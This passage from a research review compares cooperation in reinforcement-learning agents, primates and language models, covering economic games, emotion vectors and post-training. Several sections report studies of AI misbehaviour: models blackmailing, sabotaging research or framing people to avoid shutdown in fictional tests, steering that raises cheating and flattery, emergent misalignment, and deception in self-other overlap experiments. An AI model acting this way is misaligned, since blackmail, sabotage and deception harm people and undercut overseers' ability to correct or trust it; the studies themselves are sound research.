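The learning was extremely slow, however. Zheng and colleagues measured behaviour after 100 million rounds, and the players took about 60,000 rounds just to stop failing to reach deals. No monkey gets that much practice, so an animal learning from reward would need a much faster method or a useful bias to start from.

Reciprocity can emerge too. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs to one player in the version used by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*:

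| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always earns a higher reward in a single round by defecting, yet both players do better if both cooperate. Self-interested learners that play each other repeatedly often end up defecting. Weis and colleagues avoided this outcome by varying the partners. Each agent played half its 100-round games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen strategies, without being told which it was facing.

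They traced the cooperation through three steps. Playing varied partners taught the agents to work out, within a game, whom they were playing and to adjust. This adaptability made them exploitable, and a new agent trained against one of them learned to extort it, getting it to cooperate on unequal terms. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the two learning methods, this last step was unstable and some pairs fell back into defection.

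Cooperation depended on both variety among training partners and uncertainty about them. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that received a description of their partner at the start. Weis and colleagues argue that this happened because neither group needed to learn how to infer what a partner was like from its behaviour.

Agents can also cooperate because their partners can leave. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, proved this for a population in which a pair stays together only if both cooperate. Let b be the benefit of having a cooperative partner and c the extra gain from defecting. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is:

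advantage = b × variance − 2c

The variance measures how much the agents differ in their readiness to cooperate. It is zero if they are all alike, and keeping a partner is then worth no more than drawing a new one. The variance can't exceed 0.25, so b must be more than eight times c, although Russell and colleagues give the minimum as four times. The required ratio is lower when relationships last longer. If pairs always stay together or always split up, regardless of what the agents do, the population ends up defecting.

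This supports Schino and Aureli's emphasis on partner choice in primates and adds the condition that companions must differ enough to be worth choosing between. But Russell and colleagues built the staying rule into their model. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 agents had to learn whom to choose as well as how to play, and cooperation still became common.

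Recognising individuals could reduce cooperation. When agents saw only a partner's identity and last move, fewer than 30 per cent of interactions were mutually cooperative. Son and colleagues explain that a defector needed to learn only how to exploit one victim, while a cooperative agent attracted many partners and had to learn separately how to respond to each. When agents saw identity along with the last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent. Monkeys that recognise each other usually have years of shared history, so they are closer to the agents that saw more moves.

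### When cooperation stops paying

An agent that cooperates only as a strategy should stop when cooperation no longer benefits it, while an agent disposed to benefit others should continue. By that standard, the self-interested learners cooperate strategically. Partway through training, Weis and colleagues' agents mostly defected against programs that did not reciprocate cooperation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes prisoner's dilemma experiments in which defection replaced cooperation when players ignored past experience or cared little about the future.

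The coupled Possessors pass the test, since they feed a Partner that can never repay them. Their concern still has a price, though. Suppose an agent in Weis and colleagues' game meets a partner that cooperates whatever happens, and gives the partner's payoff a weight of w:

cooperate: 1 + w × 1

defect: 2 + w × (−1)

A selfish agent, with w at 0, should defect and take 2. The agent should cooperate only if w is above 0.5, so it would be undecided at 0.5, the weight Yoshida and Man used. An agent with a disposition to help can therefore also stop helping when it would have to give up too much reward. The disposition's distinguishing feature is that the agent responds to what its partner gains, even if none of that gain returns to the agent.

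A habit of cooperating may also outlast its usefulness if a programmer freezes the agent after training, just as it could through spillover. But a frozen agent's strategy can still be conditional, since Weis and colleagues' agents adjust to their partner within a game without further training. Someone who saw such an agent only with cooperative partners could easily mistake its conditional strategy for a disposition to cooperate.

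A better experiment would put selfish and coupled agents in the same world, such as Yoshida and Man's open field, with accidents frequent enough to make mutual rescue worthwhile. Once both kinds of agent had learned to help, the experimenter could introduce a companion that is permanently unable to carry food. The selfish agents should gradually abandon it, while the coupled ones should keep feeding it.

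### Partners unlike the agent

These simulated worlds are very simple. A Possessor's internal state is a single number, and it has only one companion. A monkey deciding whether to help has to deal with rank, kinship, rivals and several needs at once. Any of these could outweigh a weak social reward or give the monkey selfish reasons to help that the simulations leave out.

The agents have also had little contact with strangers. In the open field, both of Yoshida and Man's agents learned from pooled experience and used the same network, so each met practically a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues mixed players from a pool of 50, and Weis and colleagues used a wide range of simple programs, but these came from the same families in training and testing. *CooT* (2025) describes coordination with unseen partners as a fundamental challenge, even in games where all players share the same reward.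 Hughes and colleagues' agents had a related problem, because the ones that disliked being ahead were easy to exploit unless most of the group shared the dislike.

Yoshida and Man's expression reader depends most heavily on similarity between the Possessor and the Partner. If a starving Partner looked the way the Possessor looks when well fed, the Possessor would estimate that the Partner was fine. If feeding then changed the Partner's expression, the Possessor would estimate that the Partner was worse off, and the coupling would penalize the Possessor for helping. More practice would not correct this mistake, because the Possessor's reward depends on its reading of the Partner, not on the Partner's actual energy. To learn better, the Possessor would need another sign of the Partner's condition, such as whether the Partner could still move.

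## Language models trained on human text

The simulated agents learned from their own rewards and had no examples of kindness to copy. A language model learns mostly from writing, which often describes people comforting, cheating and forgiving each other.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a vast amount of mostly human writing, which produces a *base model*. A base model can continue a story about a nurse who comforts a patient or a thief who robs him. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through *post-training*, usually by having it imitate example conversations and then rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer.

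Neither stage of training gives the model an evolved social reward, but the people who wrote the text and the people whose preferences guide post-training have any such reward that humans evolved. Humans would write about comforting each other in much the same way whether they do it because of dedicated circuitry or because they learned to, and a model can learn from that writing without having the circuitry. A model's kind answer therefore shows that prosocial conduct can be acquired from others, but not that it would have arisen with nobody to learn it from.

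### Generous dictators

In the *dictator game*, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. A purely selfish player would keep everything, but people give away about 28 per cent on average. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, divide 100 units, and it gave away 46.4 per cent. It gave 49.1 per cent when the prompt described the decision-maker as "generous", and 22.1 per cent when "selfish" replaced "generous".

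*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, and three of them (GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) gave more than people did. In the ultimatum game, however, all the models except DeepSeek would accept lower offers than people would.

That is an odd combination for a player with inequity aversion. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator who keeps a share x, where x is at least half, scores:

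x − β × (x − (1 − x)) = β + x × (1 − 2β)

The dictator gains by keeping more unless β, the dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that envy, α, is at least as large as β. A responder with an α of 0.5 who gets a share s scores:

s − 0.5 × ((1 − s) − s) = 2s − 0.5

A player who gives away half out of inequity aversion should refuse any offer below a quarter. The models instead give more than people do and accept lower offers. They may have learned that a polite person shares and doesn't make a fuss, which post-training would probably encourage.

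The same Llama model invested only 16.4 per cent in a trust game, where the recipient can send money back, although it gave away nearly half in the dictator game, where nothing can come back. This difference is hard to reconcile with a stable concern for the other player. Equal division is a familiar answer to the dictator game, and the model may have been reproducing it. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) questions how robust many such results are, because they can change with the model's standing instructions or with slight rewording of the task.

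### The same model before and after post-training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models: the base model, the version trained to imitate examples, and the version that also had preference or reward training. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds in seven games. The prompt showed them either the last two rounds or the last 40.

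In one game, a donation game, a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. Ignoring future rounds, a player that gives others' payoffs a weight of w relative to its own should donate if w is greater than the amount it gives up divided by the others' total gain. That threshold is 0.42 when the others together gain 2.4 times what the player gives up, and 0.91 when they gain 1.1 times as much.

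| | Base | After imitation | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation when 40 rounds are visible instead of 2 | −1 point | −8 points | −11 points |
| Donations when others gain 2.4 times the cost | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Donations when others gain 1.1 times the cost | 54% | 13% | 9% |

*The first row averages six games. The other two rows are from the donation game with 40 rounds visible.*

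Post-training seems to have made the models less cooperative and more sensitive to their history together. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which one player stops cooperating after a partner defects, the partner sees this and stops too, and neither readily starts again. Seeing more history reduced cooperation by 6.9 points more after imitation training than in the base models, but the models varied a lot, and the 95 per cent interval ran from about 0 to 14 points.

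The base models donated 54 per cent of the time, whether this helped the others a lot or hardly at all. Guessing would produce roughly the same rate, so the donations look less like generosity. Guessing can't explain everything the models did, since they cooperated in 70 to 87 per cent of decisions in two other games. But the donation results make it risky to conclude that post-training removed a kindness the models had learned from human text.

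A decision that the prompt describes as final is better evidence of motive, because the player can't earn future cooperation. Liu and colleagues tested such decisions in a game in which players contribute to a shared pool but always earn more by keeping their money. With past rounds hidden, the imitation-trained models contributed about 52 per cent of the time and the preference-trained ones about 47 per cent. Showing them records of earlier games lowered these figures to 36 and 35 per cent. This drop resembles attitudinal reciprocity, in which an animal mirrors how its partner has just behaved. However, the effect of the records varied so much between models that the average drop could be due to chance.

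Behavior in one-shot games can also be a poor predictor of behavior in repeated ones. In a game where one volunteer can provide a benefit for everyone, the preference-trained models volunteered about 3 percentage points more often than the imitation-trained ones in single decisions, but 7 points less often over 200 rounds. The gap shifted in the same direction between single and repeated play in all seven model families.

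Another approach is to test how well models predict human decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 such decisions. In multi-round games, the base model was the better predictor in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model. It also predicted better in the first round of multi-round games, before the players had any history.

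Human writing contains plenty of haggling, grudges and retaliation, and base models seem to have learned these patterns. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models from how people behave towards how people think they should behave. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found that post-training makes models worse at predicting human behaviour across a wide range of psychological experiments. Both studies measure prediction, though, and a model can predict how people retaliate without retaliating itself.

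Language models can cooperate often without following the human pattern of reciprocity. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), three of the five models cooperated almost all the time. People cooperated more with a fixed partner than with changing ones, but the models overall cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent through 15 rounds among models that could exchange messages. In the repeated games of *CoopEval* (2026), models only occasionally mentioned reciprocity when explaining their moves.

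### Emotions inside the model

Representing emotions helps a model predict text, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. This left one pattern, or "vector", for each emotion.

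The emotion vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed as the stated dose rose from safe to dangerous.

Sofroniew and colleagues then added vectors to the model's internal activity, a method called *steering*. The model chose repeatedly between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to score each activity on the Elo scale that chess players use. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model had been evenly split between two activities, it would choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Steering also affected how often the model cheated on tasks, blackmailed people and flattered users.

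The vectors respond to the emotions of characters in a text as well as to situations involving the assistant, and they don't by themselves indicate whose emotion it is. This fits part of Millidge's argument, that an efficient learner will represent an experience in much the same way whoever is having it. However, the overlap may come from human language, which uses the same word for a speaker's own sadness and someone else's. A shared representation of sadness also doesn't imply a motivation to relieve anyone's sadness.

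Emotion representations don't depend on post-training. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine small models tested, including the base versions. However, the vectors may track kinds of situation instead of emotions, as *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues. Steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more without sounding desperate, while steering it away from "calm" made it cheat more and sound agitated. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

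Emotion doesn't seem to be the main influence on Llama's generosity in money games. Zhang and colleagues searched the model for *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and found the 2,048 that best distinguished generous from selfish prompts. Altering features related to strategy, such as splitting equally or giving the minimum, changed how much the model gave, but altering those related to positive or negative feelings had little effect.

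They also combined many of the features into a single steering vector. Steering towards generosity raised the model's investment in the trust game from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent, and steering the other way lowered it to 2.8 per cent. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model write bigger numbers.

*Social Priors* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models trained on prosocial or antisocial descriptions of AI users differed in six emotion representations. But steering the models by up to four times that difference changed how much money they transferred by at most 13 cents on average. Stronger steering had a larger effect. In both experiments, ideas about what to do with the money seem to have mattered more than anything like shared feeling.

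Steering has limits as a way to find a model's motives. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), adding an altruism vector made models talk and act more generously, but subtracting it didn't reliably make them selfish. Strong steering sometimes made their stated reasoning conflict with their choice. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that strengthening an emotion doesn't always push behaviour further in the same direction.

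### How far trained conduct carries over

If post-training gives a model a general disposition, training in one setting should change its behaviour in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional scenarios in which an AI could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests.

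The researchers first trained the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered it to about 3 per cent, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

Another set of training examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the assistant only giving advice. Training on these examples improved the model's own conduct as much as training on the largest set of scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The advice-trained model also did best in a broader audit, where training directly on the scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour.

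Most of the drop in misbehaviour came from the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent. The result resembles that of the experiment in which adults learned a Teacher's sense of fairness, because learning the reason behind a choice helps a learner deal with new cases.

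However, Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers want, often generalises poorly. In Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, for example, thousands of good examples had only a small effect even on similar tests.

A model trained to give bad advice on one narrow topic can start behaving maliciously on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues described this *emergent misalignment* in 2025. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes earlier work that traced it to features representing misaligned characters. These features became more active after the training and were causally linked to the bad behaviour.

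Human text is full of characters whose traits go together, which may be one reason why some training spreads to other behavior and some does not. A model may learn to give bad advice by playing a villain, who would also do other bad things. Thoughtful advice could likewise suggest a thoughtful character. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that its good conduct came partly from playing a character. If a monkey has a built-in social reward, that reward presumably does not depend on playing a character.

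### Making self and other more alike

Self-other overlap training borrows more directly from theories of empathy. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) cite the perception-action model and try to make a language model represent itself and others more similarly.

They use pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whom they concern. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduces the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts:

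loss = average of (activity for "yourself" − activity for "Bob")²

In the test, the model plays a character who wants to steal the same valuable object as Bob, and only that character knows which room it is in. The researchers count sending Bob to the other room as deception.

| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training | Deceptive after training, in a treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
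| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 74% | 17% | Nearly 100% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 3% | 0% |

A prompt asking for honesty had almost no effect. The training carried over well to the treasure hunt in the two larger models but not in the smallest. It only slightly lowered the scores of two models on a general test of ability.

The results are good evidence that the training changes how the model answers this kind of question, but weak evidence that it cares about Bob. A model that treats "Bob" as "yourself" will direct him to the valuable object because it would go there itself. It could do this without caring what happens to him or to the object's owner.

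Steven Byrnes thinks a related problem makes the whole proposal unworkable. A person who asks an assistant for a sandwich wants the assistant to make one for them, not for itself. A helpful assistant has to keep its own needs separate from other people's, and the training is designed to blur that distinction.

Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob by having them state where Bob thought an object was after it had been in two places. Two models remained perfectly accurate after training, and the largest fell only to 95 per cent. This shows that they still distinguished Bob's beliefs from their own, but Byrnes's objection is about needs and wants. In a better test, the model and Bob would have different needs, and the model would have to state what each should get.

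Byrnes's general argument about spillover also applies, because any further training that rewards the model for distinguishing itself from others could undo the overlap. The researchers could test how stable the overlap is by continuing ordinary training and checking whether the deception returns.

### Describing care and paying for it

A model can describe care without acting on the description. *What LLMpathy can tell us about received empathy* notes that people can feel heard and comforted by text from models that have no emotions. That comfort may matter a great deal to the person, but it is little evidence of what the model would do if helping conflicted with something else.

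In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models rated their own altruism at an average of 77.5 per cent of the maximum and made the altruistic choice 65.6 per cent of the time. These percentages are on different scales, so the gap between them means little by itself. Models that rated themselves higher tended to choose more altruistically (r = 0.36), but with only 24 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to 0.67.

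Telling a language model that it is selfless doesn't guarantee that it will make generous offers. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave models such beliefs before an ultimatum game. Even recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, did not consistently keep as little for themselves as the belief implied.

Models usually give up nothing real in these tests. The 46 units that Llama gives away, for example, are imaginary. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, tried to make helping require a sacrifice by having models choose between completing a task and helping someone in distress. In one scenario, stopping to help a person who was being harassed got in the way of collecting coins.

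Cadile could distinguish empathic from task-focused text almost perfectly using the internal activity of three models, including one trained to remove safety restrictions. Steering also changed the responses of all three, although pushing the unrestricted model away from empathy made its output incoherent. But the test used only 15 pairs of texts, and even highly empathic responses scored below zero on Cadile's measure of empathy. Cadile suggests the measure may have detected a lack of focus on the task instead of empathy. The sacrifice involved, losing coins in a story, was also very mild.

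The blackmail test has higher stakes, at least within the scenario, because the AI may have to accept being shut down and failing at its goal. Kutasov and colleagues' advice-trained model usually accepted this. But they think the original model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. Their training may have changed what kind of story the model expected, as well as what it would do if the stakes were real.

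Losing reward during training is probably the closest a language model comes to giving up something real, as an animal does when it gives up food. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later reward-based training, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not work against the improvements. They do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

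A harder test would train a well-behaved language model in a game where helping lowers its reward and the partner can never help in return. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents kept helping in that situation because the partner's need was part of their own reward. A language model without that reward term would help only because of its earlier training, and each unrewarded act would weaken that tendency. How quickly its helping declined would be a better measure of its disposition than how much imaginary money it gave away.

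### Reading animal results across

The best reason to apply animal research to language models is that both can learn from the behaviour of others, and models learn from humans, who are closely related to the other apes. If human emotions share patterns with those of other primates, a model trained on human writing about emotions will learn some of those patterns. Findings about which emotions lead to helping and which to withdrawal might then help predict how a model will behave, even though it inherited no emotional circuitry. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering results support this comparison, because emotion vectors often push the model towards what a person with that emotion might do.

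Language models may be a poor guide to primates because they acquire their behaviour differently. A model learns about embraces from written descriptions, whereas a chimpanzee that embraces a victim has read none and has itself been held. Its training text may also describe the dictator game, the ultimatum game and the capuchin cucumber experiment, so the model can give the expected answer without any social motive. Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex changes how a rat responds to another's pain, while changing sentiment features in Llama barely alters how much it gives. *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary by the neuroscience laboratory Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains, though it expects the methods of analysis to be useful.

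The case against using language models as evidence about primates is stronger when the question is where concern for others comes from. A model could learn kindness from text written by people who may have a built-in social reward, so a kind model doesn't show that monkeys could be kind without one. A fairer test would train a model on text that shows no concern for others, but so much human writing shows it that removing it would leave a very strange language. Researchers could more easily invent a small artificial world, generate text about selfish characters who live in it, and see whether a model trained only on that text ever has one character help another even though helping leaves it worse off.

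The controls from animal experiments are easier to apply to language models than the results are. Just as a chimpanzee can be tested without a partner, a language model could be asked to divide 100 units between itself and an account that nobody will ever open. If it still gave away 46, the original gift would be very little evidence of concern for the other player.
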